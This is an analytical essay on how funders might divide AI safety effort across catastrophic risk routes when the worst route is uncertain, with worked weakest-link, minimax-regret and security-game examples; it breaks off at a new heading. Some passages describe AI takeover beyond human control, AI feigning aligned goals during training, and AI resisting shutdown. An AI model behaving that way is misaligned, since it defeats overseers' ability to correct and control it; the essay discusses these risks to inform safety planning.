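# Allocating AI safety effort when the worst risk route is unknown

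## The allocation problem when the worst route is known

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of it deals with everyday failures, such as a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, and part deals with catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophe as widespread harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for the work on catastrophe, but they have limited money and trained people, so they have to choose what to work on.

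AI could lead to catastrophe in several ways, so a funder can make great progress against one danger and still leave the world about as exposed as before, because another danger was larger. The allocation problem is how to divide effort among the dangers to reduce the chance of any catastrophe as much as possible. It is easiest to understand in an idealised case where the funder knows exactly how large each danger is.

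### Routes and residual risk

A route is a distinct causal path to AI catastrophe. Writers on the subject often discuss these five:

- Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended, takes control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".
- Someone who already means harm uses AI to build a weapon, most often a biological or chemical one in these discussions.
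- A small group uses AI to seize power over a country, or over more than one.
- AI in military systems shortens the time for checking a warning, and a crisis between armed states escalates before anyone can stop it.
- Humans lose influence little by little as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, a process that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue could become irreversible without any sudden takeover.

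These routes need different kinds of work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a model that helps a terrorist may be following its instructions perfectly. Research on giving AI the right goals would therefore not by itself close the weapons route. Kulveit and Douglas's group likewise argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

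The residual risk of a route is the probability that it leads to catastrophe given all the safety work to date. The worst route, also called the bottleneck or the weakest link, is the one with the most residual risk at a given time. An estimate of residual risk means little unless it specifies the event and the period. Sienicki and Sienicki separate human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and the worst route may well differ between them. For example, an engineered pandemic could kill millions and still leave a society that recovers, whereas gradual disempowerment might kill nobody for decades.

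### The strict weakest-link structure

Let r1, r2, ..., rn stand for the residual risks of n routes, and R for overall risk. The strict weakest-link structure is the assumption that

R = max(r1, r2, ..., rn).

Equivalently, if si = 1 − ri is the probability of surviving route i, then the overall probability of survival is S = min(s1, s2, ..., sn). Progress on any route except the worst does not change S.

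The formula comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. Economists usually assumed that the community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his 1983 paper of the same title, instead uses X = min xi, where xi is the contribution of person i and X is the amount that everyone gets. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the example of a city wall of uneven height, where the chance of holding off an attack depends on the lowest point and adding stone anywhere else doesn't help.

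If each section of Varian's wall has its own builder and nobody coordinates them, the wall gets no higher than the builder with the lowest benefit relative to cost wants it to be. Separate funders who each looked after one route would have the same problem. The simplest version of the allocation problem avoids it by assuming that one funder controls the whole budget.

Layers of protection combine in the opposite way from routes. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen et al.) describes four layers of safety, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive if it holds, whereas every route has to stay closed. If two independent layers fail 30 and 20 percent of the time, both fail together 6 percent of the time. Cutting the weaker layer's failure rate by one percentage point lowers that figure by 0.2 points, but cutting the stronger layer's rate by one point lowers it by 0.3. The advice to work on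 the weakest part therefore does not apply to layers.

### Working the known case

Suppose the risk of takeover by misaligned AI is 30 percent, the risk from AI-aided weapons is 20 percent, and the risk of a seizure of power is 10 percent. These figures are invented. Suppose also that each unit of effort on a route cuts that route's remaining risk by one percentage point.

The first 10 units all go to takeover, which lowers its risk from 30 to 20 percent, the same as weapons. Overall risk falls by one point per unit. After that, a unit spent on takeover alone would not lower overall risk, because weapons would keep it at 20 percent. The next 20 units therefore go half to takeover and half to weapons, which brings both down to 10 percent, the same as seizure of power. Any remaining units are split among all three routes.

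The rule is to fund the worst route until its risk equals that of the next worst, and then to fund the tied routes so that they stay equal. This reaches any target for overall risk with the least funding. To get overall risk down to 15 percent, for example, a funder must bring every route above 15 percent down to 15, and has no reason to fund the others. That takes 15 units on takeover and 5 on weapons, and no other plan does it with fewer than 20 units.

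With a budget of 15 units, the rule puts 12.5 on takeover and 2.5 on weapons, which leaves overall risk at 17.5 percent. Concentrating the whole budget on takeover would cut takeover risk to 15 percent but leave weapons risk at 20 percent. Diversifying, with 5 units on each route, would leave takeover risk at 25 percent. So even with perfect knowledge, one can concentrate too much, though the equal split does worse in this example.

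The effort needed for each further point also rises, from one unit while takeover alone is the worst route to two once weapons is level with it and three once all the routes are level. Varian concludes that reliability inherently takes more effort in a weakest-link system, because everyone has to contribute to raising it. In his model, the builders of a wall should stop when the benefit of a little more height only equals the effort of raising every section.

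Suppose instead that reducing weapons risk by one point costs three units, while reducing takeover risk by one point still costs one. Once the two risks are tied, each further point off overall risk costs four units, and weapons, the more expensive route, gets three of them. Before the tie, the price of work on weapons does not affect the allocation. Under the strict structure, cheap progress on a route that is not the worst has no value, though a funder used to looking for the best return per dollar would be inclined to favour the cheaper route.

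### When survival probabilities multiply

Now suppose instead that the routes are statistically independent, so that whether one brings catastrophe has no bearing on whether another does. Humanity has to survive all of them, and the survival probabilities multiply:

S = s1 × s2 × ... × sn.

If the probability of survival is 0.7 for takeover, 0.8 for weapons and 0.9 for seizure of power, overall survival is 0.504. Overall risk is then 49.6 percent, compared with 30 percent under the strict structure. Raising survival on takeover, the worst route, by one percentage point adds 0.72 points (0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9) to overall survival, which is slightly more than the same improvement adds on weapons (0.63) or seizure of power (0.56).

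If each route takes the same effort to reduce, this slight lead is enough to keep the order of effort as before: takeover first, then takeover and weapons together, then all three. But the loss in survival from departing from that order changes. The table gives overall survival, in percent, after 10 units of effort.

| Where the 10 units go | Strict weakest link | Independent routes |
|---|---|---|
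| Nowhere (starting point) | 70.0 | 50.4 |
| All on takeover | 80.0 | 57.6 |
| All on weapons | 70.0 | 56.7 |
| All on seizure of power | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| A third on each | 73.3 | 57.0 |

An equal split gives up two thirds of the possible gain under the strict structure, but only about half a point out of seven with independent routes. With independent routes, weapons should come first if reducing weapons risk by a point takes over an eighth less effort than reducing takeover risk by a point. Under the strict structure, weapons should not come first however little effort they take.

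Under multiplication, how much more it is worth to reduce the worst risk than the others depends on how large the risks are. If the three risks were 3, 2 and 1 percent, taking a percentage point off the largest would be worth only about 2 percent more than taking one off the smallest, and the choice would depend almost entirely on how much effort each reduction takes. If one risk were 90 percent and another 10, a point off the larger would be worth nine times as much. Someone who thinks takeover is close to certain therefore has good reason to concentrate on it even without believing in the strict structure.

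### How strong the assumption is

Read literally as a statement about probabilities, the strict structure requires the routes to overlap heavily. For example, one hidden quantity, such as how competently the world handles AI, might be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, with takeover happening below 30, a weapons catastrophe below 20, and seizure of power below 10. Takeover would then happen in every world where either of the other two did, so overall risk would be exactly 30 percent. If the routes never coincided, the risks would add up to 60 percent, and cutting any route's risk by one percentage point would lower overall risk by the same amount.

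There are reasons to expect some overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki call their pathways "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent", and note that competition between developers can weaken the safeguards on which several pathways depend. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks that a person who attempted a coup with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If that is right, some worlds with a coup attempt are also worlds with an AI takeover. In the example, partial overlap would put overall risk between 30 and 49.6 percent. Neither source measures the overlap, and partial overlap is much less than the complete overlap that the strict formula needs.

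The strict structure is also sensitive to how risks are divided into routes. Chin works with six catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. He says the way overviews of the field categorise such risks seems fairly subjective. Suppose someone splits takeover, at 30 percent, into two independent routes of about 16 percent each, perhaps sudden and gradual loss of control. Weapons, at 20 percent, is now the worst route, so the formula puts overall risk at 20 percent instead of 30, although the actual risk is the same. Multiplying survival probabilities avoids this problem, because the two new routes together still give a survival probability of about 0.7.

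Economists have studied cases between these extremes. Hirshleifer ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Weights of 1, 0, 0 and so on produce the weakest link, equal weights of 1 produce the ordinary sum, and weights that decline more gradually produce something in between. Cornes (2007) also treats the weakest link as the extreme case of a broader class of "weaker-link" situations. For AI routes, a weight of one half on the second-worst route would mean that work on it deserves priority once it costs less than half as much per point. The weighted sum is a score for comparing plans rather than a probability, but it shows that a funder has to judge how much weight each route deserves. The case for concentrating on the worst route weakens as the true structure moves from the strict weakest link toward the product, and nobody has shown that the strict weakest link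 is the right starting point for real AI risks.

### What the known case hides

A real funder has to estimate which route is worst. If the funder mistakes weapons for the worst route and spends all 10 units there, overall risk under the strict structure stays at 30 percent, 10 points above what the same money could have achieved. With independent routes, the same mistake leaves risk 0.9 points above what was achievable. The strict structure provides the strongest reason to concentrate the budget, but it also makes a wrong estimate most damaging. Uncertainty about which route is worst can therefore be a reason to spread the budget even if the strict structure holds.

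Funding a route can also change which route is worst. In the worked example, the funder knows that each unit removes one point, and so knows when to start funding work on weapons. If each unit actually removes two points, takeover reaches 20 percent after 5 units, and spending the next 5 on takeover alone does not reduce overall risk. If each unit removes only half a point, takeover is still at 25 percent after 10 units, and moving half the effort to weapons on schedule would be premature. The ranking can also shift for reasons the funder doesn't control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for regular reassessment of priorities because risks change as AI capabilities develop and evidence accumulates.

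## How uncertainty about the worst route spreads the budget

A funder who knows which route is worst has no reason to fund any other until the risks are equal, but one who doesn't know has to weight each route by its chance of being worst. That chance depends on the evidence and on the allocation itself, because work on a route makes it less likely to remain the worst.

### The value of a little more effort

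Let xi be the effort spent on route i, and ri(xi) the residual risk that remains after it. Under the strict weakest-link structure, overall risk is the largest of these. Since the funder is unsure of the risks, the natural aim is to minimise the expected value

E[max(r1(x1), r2(x2), ..., rn(xn))],

which is the average of overall risk across all the ways things might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. This average is itself a probability of catastrophe. Someone who thinks overall risk is equally likely to be 40 percent or 10 percent should put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent.

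To work out what a little more effort on one route is worth, imagine 100 equally likely versions of the world that differ in how dangerous each route is. Suppose route i is the worst in 30 of them. In the other 70, extra effort on route i leaves overall risk where it was. In those 30, overall risk falls by as much as the risk of route i falls. If that fall averages 2 percentage points, the extra effort lowers expected overall risk by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. In general,

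marginal value of effort on route i = (chance that i is worst) × (expected reduction in i's risk, given that i is worst).

If this value were higher on one funded route than on another, the funder could lower expected risk by moving a little money between them. At the best allocation, therefore, the marginal value is the same on every funded route and no higher on any unfunded one. As long as returns on a route never increase with effort, any allocation that meets this condition is the best available. (The formula leaves out exact ties, where the funder has to work on the tied routes together, as in the known case.)

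Project schedulers use the same weight. A project with parallel chains of tasks finishes when the longest chain finishes, and nobody knows in advance exactly how long each task will take. Schedulers call the probability that a task or chain turns out to be on the longest, or critical, path its criticality index. If a chain has a criticality index of 0.6, shortening it slightly brings the project's expected finish forward by 0.6 of the time cut from the chain.

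Both parts of the formula matter. Suppose the risk on route A is 25 percent for certain, while the risk on route B is 60 percent with probability 0.45 and 5 percent otherwise. B has the higher average risk, at about 30 percent, but A is more likely to be the worst route. If a unit of effort takes one point off either route's risk, it is worth 0.55 points on A and 0.45 on B, so A should come first. If it instead removes a tenth of either route's risk, it is worth about 1.4 points on A and 2.7 on B, because B's risk is 60 percent when it is the worst route. A funder who ranked routes only by average risk would get the first case wrong, and one who ranked them only by their chance of being worst would get the second wrong.

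### An example with two routes

The following figures are invented to illustrate the result. With probability 0.6, route A carries a risk of 40 percent and route B a risk of 10 percent. With probability 0.4, the two risks are swapped. The budget is one unit of effort. Putting x units into a route multiplies its risk by e^(−x), so half a unit removes 39 percent of the risk and a whole unit removes 63 percent.

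Whichever route starts out worst stays worst however the funder divides the budget. Even if the whole unit goes to the 40 percent route, its risk only falls to 14.7 percent, which is still above 10. If the funder spends a on A and 1 − a on B, expected overall risk in percentage points is therefore

24e^(−a) + 16e^(−(1 − a)),

where 24 is 0.6 × 40 and 16 is 0.4 × 40. The first bit of effort is worth 24 points per unit on A but only 16 on B, so it should go to A. The value of work on A falls as the money goes in, and reaches 16 after about 0.4 of the budget. From then on the funder should divide what is left equally, which gives A about 0.7 and B about 0.3.

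| Allocation | Risk if A is worst (%) | Risk if B is worst (%) | Expected risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| All on A | 14.7 | 40.0 | 24.8 |
| 70 percent on A, 30 on B | 19.9 | 29.6 | 23.8 |
| Equal split | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| All on B | 40.0 | 14.7 | 29.9 |

The three middle rows differ little. Concentrating on A leaves the risk one point higher than the best split does, and dividing equally leaves it half a point higher, but all three take at least 15 points off the starting risk. The only serious mistake here is backing the less likely route. A funder who learned which route was worst before spending anything could cut the risk to 14.7 percent, so better evidence would help far more than a finer division of the money.

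The best split is quite sensitive to the probability that A is the worst route. If A and B are equally likely to be worst, each should get half the budget. If the probability for A is 0.65, A should get 81 percent, and at 0.7 it should get 92 percent. Above about 0.73, the funder should spend the whole budget on A, because even the last dollar does more good there than the first dollar would do on B.

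The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With less than about 0.4 units to spend, a funder who puts the odds at 60 to 40 should give everything to A. With three units, the best split is 57 to 43. As a field gets more money, it should therefore spend a larger share on routes that looked like second choices when it was small, even if beliefs about the risks haven't changed.

These results apply to the total spent by all funders. Suppose other funders have already divided nearly the whole budget equally between A and B. Another dollar is then worth one and a half times as much on A as on B, so a donor with 1% of the budget should give all of it to A. Small donors and individual researchers can each specialise in one route while the field as a whole stays diversified.

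The example also assumes the strict structure. If the routes are instead independent, so that survival probabilities multiply, the less dangerous route also adds to overall risk. This gives the funder another reason to work on both, and the best split moves closer to equal, at about 62 to 38. Concentrating on A is then 2.2 points worse than the best split, about twice the gap under the strict structure. Neither version allows for attackers who choose their route after seeing where the defences are, which would make the odds depend on the allocation.

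### When uncertainty does not spread the budget

Uncertainty alone does not make diversifying worthwhile. Suppose the two routes and their odds are the same as before, the budget is 10 units, and each unit of effort takes one percentage point off a route's risk however much effort that route has already received. A unit put into A lowers overall risk by one point with probability 0.6, and a unit put into B does so with probability 0.4. These probabilities don't change as effort is added, so every unit should go to A. Expected risk is 34 percent with everything on A, 35 percent with an equal split and 36 percent with everything on B.

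The budget stays on one route in this case for two reasons. First, returns are constant, so the tenth unit on A does as much as the first. Second, the budget is too small to close the 30-point gap between the routes, so work on A can never make B the worst route in a world where A started out worst. With a budget of 40 units, the first 30 would still go to A. A and B would then be level in the worlds where A started out worse, and the funder should divide the remaining 10 equally between them.

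Smaller gaps can make a funder diversify even when returns are constant. Suppose B's risk is 25 percent for certain, while A's is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 40 percent. A has a 75 percent chance of being worst, so the funder spends on A first. Five units lower A's range to 15 to 35 percent and its chance of being worst to 50 percent. A unit is then worth the same on either route, and the funder should split any further money equally to keep it that way. With a budget of 10 units, A gets 7.5 and B gets 2.5.

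Ease of progress also matters more than it does when the worst route is known, because at odds of 60 to 40, progress on the less likely route still has some expected value. If each of the 10 units took two points off B but only one off A, a unit would be worth 0.8 points on B and 0.6 on A, and the whole budget should go to B even though A is more likely to be the worst route. A funder who is unsure which route is worst therefore has some reason to ask where progress is easiest.

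Increasing returns favour concentrating the budget on one route. Suppose work on a route achieves nothing until it has received the whole unit of budget, and then cuts the risk by 63 percent. Any split leaves overall risk at 40 percent, while putting everything on A lowers it to 24.8 percent. Some research programmes may work this way, for instance if a safety method is useless until a company can rely on it. A funder who believes most of the available work is like this should put the whole budget on the likelier route.

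### Work that lowers several risks at once

Cross-cutting work lowers the residual risk of several routes at once. Easing the race between AI developers might be an example, since competition can weaken safeguards common to several routes. The marginal value of cross-cutting work is the sum, over all routes, of each route's chance of being worst times how much the work reduces that route's residual risk. Work that helps with every route lowers overall risk whichever route turns out to be worst, whereas specialised work on B does nothing for overall risk if A is worst.

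In the two-route example, suppose that effort x on cross-cutting work multiplies both risks by e^(−kx), where k is its effectiveness compared with specialised work. Spending the whole budget this way leaves overall risk at 40e^(−k) percent, whichever route is worst. This equals the 23.8 percent left by the best specialised split when k is about 0.52, so cross-cutting work does equally well if it is about 52 percent as effective on each route as work designed for that route.

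The more certain the funder is about which route is worst, the more effective cross-cutting work has to be relative to specialised work. If route A has a 90 percent chance of being the worst, cross-cutting work has to be 84 percent as effective, and if A is certainly the worst, it has to be just as effective. The required figure falls when there are more routes. With three routes that are equally likely to be the worst, cross-cutting work only has to be a third as effective.

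A funder can also combine the two kinds of work. When cross-cutting work is 52 percent effective, the best plan puts about a third of the budget on A and the rest on cross-cutting work, which brings expected risk down to 23.5 percent. Specialised work on A comes first because A initially accounts for 60 percent of expected risk. Once that share has fallen to 52 percent, cross-cutting work reduces expected risk more.

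A safety technique may fail, a possibility these figures leave out. Suppose a cross-cutting technique has a 65 percent chance of being 80 percent as effective as specialised work and a 35 percent chance of doing nothing. Its average effectiveness is still 52 percent, but expected risk with the whole budget on it is 25.7 percent, which is worse than concentrating on A with specialised work that is certain to succeed. (Specialised work can also fail, which would worsen its figures too.) Splitting the budget equally between two such techniques lowers expected risk to 24.7 percent if they succeed or fail independently, but gains nothing if they always fail together.

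*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail together. In its example, ten techniques serve as layers of protection, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is 10 percent, the same as with one technique.

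Dung and Mai then go through seven techniques for aligning AI and judge which of seven general conditions would defeat each one. Three of the techniques are easy to add to the way companies already train models:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kind they rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model gives the ratings.
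- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

In their table, all three techniques fail under five of the seven conditions. These include AI pretending during training to share its developers' goals, and tasks where judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing one. Money divided among the techniques would therefore buy much less protection than one would expect from three techniques.

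Other combinations, such as debate and representation engineering, look better in theory. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to the table, the only condition under which both clearly fail is when a model behaves well in training but generalises from it in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances.

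Their table is based on argument rather than experiment, and they describe the analysis as highly exploratory. It gives no probabilities, so nobody can use it to calculate how often two techniques would fail together. All seven techniques are ways of aligning AI, so they bear mainly on takeover by misaligned systems. A funder choosing cross-cutting work would benefit from asking what would make that work fail, and whether the rest of the portfolio would fail for the same reason.

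### The analogy with finance

Some people argue that AI safety work should be diversified like an investment portfolio. Investors don't put everything into the asset with the highest expected return, because they would be ruined if it failed, and on this view a research field should not rely entirely on its favourite approach either. Supporters point to the years when many AI safety researchers worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, while the wider machine learning community was concentrating on deep learning more broadly. Deep learning turned out to be at least as promising, and they think more safety researchers should have worked on it earlier.

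People who reject the comparison with investing reply that investors diversify to reduce variance, and may accept a lower average return for a steadier one. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has no such reason to prefer a steady outcome, and should make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible. Each extra person should therefore work where they reduce the risk most, which depends on their skills and on whether returns in a field are rising or falling. If alignment work only helps once it is fully mature, it could be right to devote all of it to the most likely path to advanced AI.

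The derivation supports the critics about the aim. Expected overall risk is already the probability of catastrophe, and a funder who minimises it ignores variance. But the 70/30 split minimises that probability, beating concentration on A by one point, because the last 30 percent of the budget does more good on B than it would on A. So the supporters of diversifying can reach their conclusion without the comparison to investors. They need diminishing returns, or routes close enough in risk that work on one can make another the worst.

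Concentrating the budget can be the best plan even when it might achieve nothing. In the example with constant returns, the funder does best by putting everything on A, despite a 40 percent chance that B turns out to be worst and the money achieves nothing. The critics are also right about mature alignment work, where returns increase and splitting can waste the whole budget. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly returns fall as people join a given line of work, which neither side has measured. The critics expect returns to rise for the first few people in a field, since it is hard to do research alone, and to fall later.

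The idea of a portfolio has a longer history in AI safety. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that the field is speculative because nobody knows what future systems will look like, so different teams should work from different assumptions. Some of the research might prove useless, but a portfolio would make it more likely that "at least some of us will be right". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of aligning AI, similarly described pursuing several research directions at once as a hedge in case some of the problems proved unsolvable in practice.

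Dung and Mai offer a recent version of the same view. They contrast the older search for one very dependable technique with using several redundant ones, and they cite documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that appeal to layered protection. They would also keep some methods in reserve, such as a way of training AI systems to be less likely to resist being shut down, in case systems began to do so. Their request for techniques with different failure modes is a more specific version of Krakovna's request for teams with different assumptions.

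However, like layers of protection, a portfolio of approaches to one problem differs from a portfolio of routes. One successful approach to alignment may be enough, in which case it makes sense to maximise the chance that at least one team is right. Krakovna's argument supports varied work on each route, but dividing money between routes requires the marginal-value calculation.

### When nobody knows the odds

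The calculation requires a probability that A is the worst route, and a funder may have no good basis for one. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The funder lists the possible states of the world. In each state, an allocation's regret is how much more risk it leaves than the best allocation for that state would. The funder then picks the allocation whose largest regret is smallest.

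In the two-route example, the best allocation in hindsight leaves a risk of 14.7 percent, whichever route is worst. If the funder puts everything on A and B turns out to be worst, the risk is 40 percent and the regret is 25.3 points. The 70/30 split has a maximum regret of 14.9 points. An equal split leaves a risk of 24.3 percent either way, so its regret is 9.5 points, and no other split has a lower maximum regret. A funder who applies the rule therefore divides the money equally, even though 70/30 would be better for someone who trusted the 60 to 40 odds.

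Choosing the allocation with the lowest risk in the worst state also gives an equal split here, but this rule can easily fail to favor any allocation. Suppose the list includes a state in which a third route carries a 50 percent risk that the funder cannot afford to lower. The worst case is then 50 percent for every allocation, so the rule no longer helps the funder choose. Minimax regret still gives the equal split, because no allocation could have done better in that state and regret there is zero for all of them.

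The economist Manski (2009) made the general case for diversifying on these grounds in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*. His usual setting is a planner who has to choose medical or social treatments for a population without knowing which is better. He argues that the planner may want to give different treatments to people who look identical, to cope with this uncertainty.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates the simplest version. The planner knows only that the average outcome of treatment A lies between LA and UA, and that of treatment B between LB and UB. If either could be the better one, minimax regret assigns to B the fraction

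(UB − LA) / [(UB − LA) + (UA − LB)].

Giving everyone A could lose at most UB − LA, and giving everyone B could lose at most UA − LB. Suppose A cures between 30 and 60 percent of patients and B cures between 20 and 80 percent. Giving everyone A could then lose up to 50 percentage points and giving everyone B up to 40, so B gets 50/90 of the patients, or about 56 percent. With this split, the largest possible regret is about 22 points. A planner who judged each treatment by its worst outcome would give everyone A, because A cures at least 30 percent of patients and B may cure only 20 percent.

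In this model, every additional patient on a treatment adds the same amount to the average outcome, so the result does not depend on diminishing returns. The same is true of the AI example with constant returns, where each of 10 units removes one point of risk. A funder minimising expected risk puts everything on A, which has a largest regret of 10 points. An equal split has a largest regret of 5, so a funder using minimax regret would divide the money. Whether the funder diversifies at all therefore depends on the rule, and a funder who ignores usable odds accepts an extra point of expected risk.

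Planners cannot always divide a population. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms often require the same treatment for everyone. The planner in the medical example would then have to accept a largest regret of 40 points instead of 22. A funder of AI safety doesn't face this constraint, because routes to catastrophe have no claim to equal treatment, but some of its choices may still be all-or-nothing, such as whether to set up a laboratory. Manski also points out that a planner who treats successive groups of people can learn from diversifying. This benefit matters more for deciding when to move effort than for deciding how to divide it at first.

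The main objection to minimax regret is that the answer depends on which states the funder lists. The formulas in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) use only the listed state in which each choice would lose the most, regardless of how likely that state is. In the two-route example, adding a state in which B carries a risk of 80 percent and A a risk of 10 percent raises B's share of the budget from half to about 63 percent, even if the new state is very unlikely. If the funder instead adds a third route, with a state in which it carries the 40 percent risk and the others 10 percent, that route gets a third of the budget, however far-fetched it is.

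Rules that divide money equally have a similar weakness. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum post about investment research by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, reports that an equal division is close to optimal when an investor wants to maximize the lowest expected return and is very unsure about all the options to a similar degree. If this carries over to AI safety, each of five routes would get a fifth of the money. But if someone counted takeover as two routes, its share would rise from a fifth to a third. The result also needs the uncertainty to be similar across options, and there is no obvious reason to think people are as unsure about AI-aided weapons as about gradual disempowerment.

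Funders are probably rarely completely ignorant of the odds, though. A funder may be unable to defend a probability of exactly 0.6 but be fairly confident that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The rule can use that range if the funder measures regret as the extra expected risk compared with the best split for the true odds. The resulting split is close to 70/30, and its expected risk is at most about half a point higher than that of the best split. In this example, the range is enough for a sensible choice, and a funder may find it easier to defend than a single number or a complete list of states.

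## Models in which an attacker finds the weak point first

In the calculations so far, the funder does not know which route is worst, but nobody is searching for the route that the funder neglected. Some routes involve attackers who would search for it. A person who wants to build a weapon with AI can try several models and kinds of weapon, then use whatever works. Such an attacker may know more than the defender about where the weak point is, and can change plans after seeing the defences.

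For decades, computer security defenders have repaired one flaw only for attackers to find another. Böhme and Moore (2010) give the example of botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam and host fraudulent websites. Botnet operators concentrate on the most careless internet providers and move on when a provider cleans up or shuts down.

### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore first published their iterated weakest link model in 2009. It is "iterated" because the defender and the attacker meet repeatedly. The defender owns an asset, such as a company's computer system, and faces a list of threats, each of which is one way of attacking it. Every threat has a matching defence that blocks it, at a price. Their main example uses these figures:

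- The asset is worth $1 million and earns $50,000 a round.
- A successful attack costs the defender $25,000.
- There are 25 threats. The defender expects the cheapest to cost an attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on up to $39,000.

The true cost of each threat differs from the expected cost by a random amount. Sigma, the standard deviation of this difference in thousands of dollars, measures how uncertain the defender is. When sigma is 1, the defender ranks the threats by cost in roughly the right order. When sigma is 8, a threat that looks expensive may well be one of the cheapest. The attacker knows all the true costs.

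In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block. The attacker then finds the cheapest remaining threat and uses it only if it costs no more than the $25,000 that a successful attack brings in.

Suppose first that the defender knows the true costs. Only the first 11 threats, which cost the attacker $25,000 or less, are profitable; the twelfth costs $26,000. A defender who blocks all 11 is safe, but one who blocks only 10 loses as much as one who blocks none, because the attacker uses the eleventh. As in the earlier case of increasing returns, the defender gains nothing until the work is complete.

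The table gives the best number of defences as uncertainty rises for three kinds of defender: one who decides once, one who can add defences after each round, and one who can add them but faces switching costs. For the last two, the number is how many defences to start with.

| Sigma | One decision: defences | One decision: rounds with an attack (%) | Repeated decisions: starting defences | Repeated decisions: rounds with an attack (%) | With switching costs: starting defences |
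|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 9 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 15.7 | 9 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 32.7 | 0 |

### Why a very uncertain defender gives up

A defender who decides only once buys 11 defences when sigma is 0, 12 when it is 1 and none when it is 4. The reason depends on what the defences cost. Böhme and Moore report a return on security spending of 51.5 percent for 11 defences and 31.2 percent for 12, which implies costs of about $16,500 and $18,600 a round. These amounts fit a price of $1,000 per defence plus $100 for every pair of defences, to account for possible interference between them.

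When sigma is 1, the twelfth threat probably costs the attacker more than $25,000. With 11 defences, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one of the remaining threats is profitable, so the defender can expect to lose about $4,500 a round. The twelfth defence costs about $2,100 and cuts the expected loss to $600. A thirteenth would cost more than the $600 it could save. Moderate uncertainty therefore leads the defender to protect against slightly more threats, as a margin of safety around those that look cheapest.

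When sigma is 4, profitable threats could be almost anywhere on the list, so a small margin no longer covers them. The first 12 defences leave a 66 percent chance of an attack. Blocking only a few threats would waste money, because an attack would still be almost certain. Of the sets that would stop most attacks, the first 15 defences have the lowest total of spending and expected losses, about $31,400 a round. They cost $25,500 a round and still leave a 24 percent chance of an attack. A defender who buys nothing does better, losing $25,000 a round.

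Surrender makes sense only if the defender is free to keep the money and can bear the losses. In the example, the asset earns twice what an attack costs, so a defender who suffers an attack every round still makes a profit. If each attack instead cost the defender $250,000, while the attacker's gain stayed at $25,000, the best choice when sigma is 4 would be about 20 defences rather than none.

When sigma is 4, a budget that pays for 12 defences lowers the chance of an attack from near certainty to 66 percent, which is clearly worth having if the money has no other use. In this model, then, high uncertainty about the worst route is no reason to leave a fixed AI safety budget unspent. The case for surrender could matter to a government or company deciding how large the budget should be, but only if the possible loss is small enough to accept.

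### Letting attacks show where to defend

If the defender can act again after each round, an attack gives the defender some useful information, namely which threat was the weakest. The defender can block that threat from then on, and doesn't need to guess as much in advance. When sigma is 1, the defender should start with 9 defences instead of 12, accepting more attacks to spend less on defences that turn out to be unnecessary.

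In a game of 25 rounds, the percentages in the table amount to about one and a half successful attacks when sigma is 1, four when it is 4, and eight when it is 8. If the defender adds one defence after each of these attacks, it ends up with about 11 defences in all three cases. A defender who knew the true costs from the start would also buy about 11. The uncertain defender therefore ends up with much the same protection, but has to learn the costs from successful attacks.

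Waiting raises the defender's own return on security spending. When sigma is 1, the return rises from 31.2 to 52.8 percent. When sigma is 4 or 8, a defender who had to decide once would give up, but one who can wait earns 35.2 or 18.9 percent, respectively. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the security breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy rather than signs of incompetence. They also point out that the model leaves out the harm a breach does to other people, so a company's best strategy may still be bad for the public.

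Switching costs make waiting less attractive. Böhme and Moore call them sunk costs, and include them because security measures often need a lot of capital upfront. With these costs, the defender starts with 10 defences instead of 9 when sigma is 1, and 9 instead of 7 when it is 4. When sigma is 8, the defender gives up again, because the repairs would cost more than they save. A laboratory or a team of specialists takes time and money to set up, so an AI safety funder probably has switching costs as well. At moderate uncertainty, that is a reason to start more lines of work early instead of waiting to see which are needed.

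### Fraud on UK payment cards

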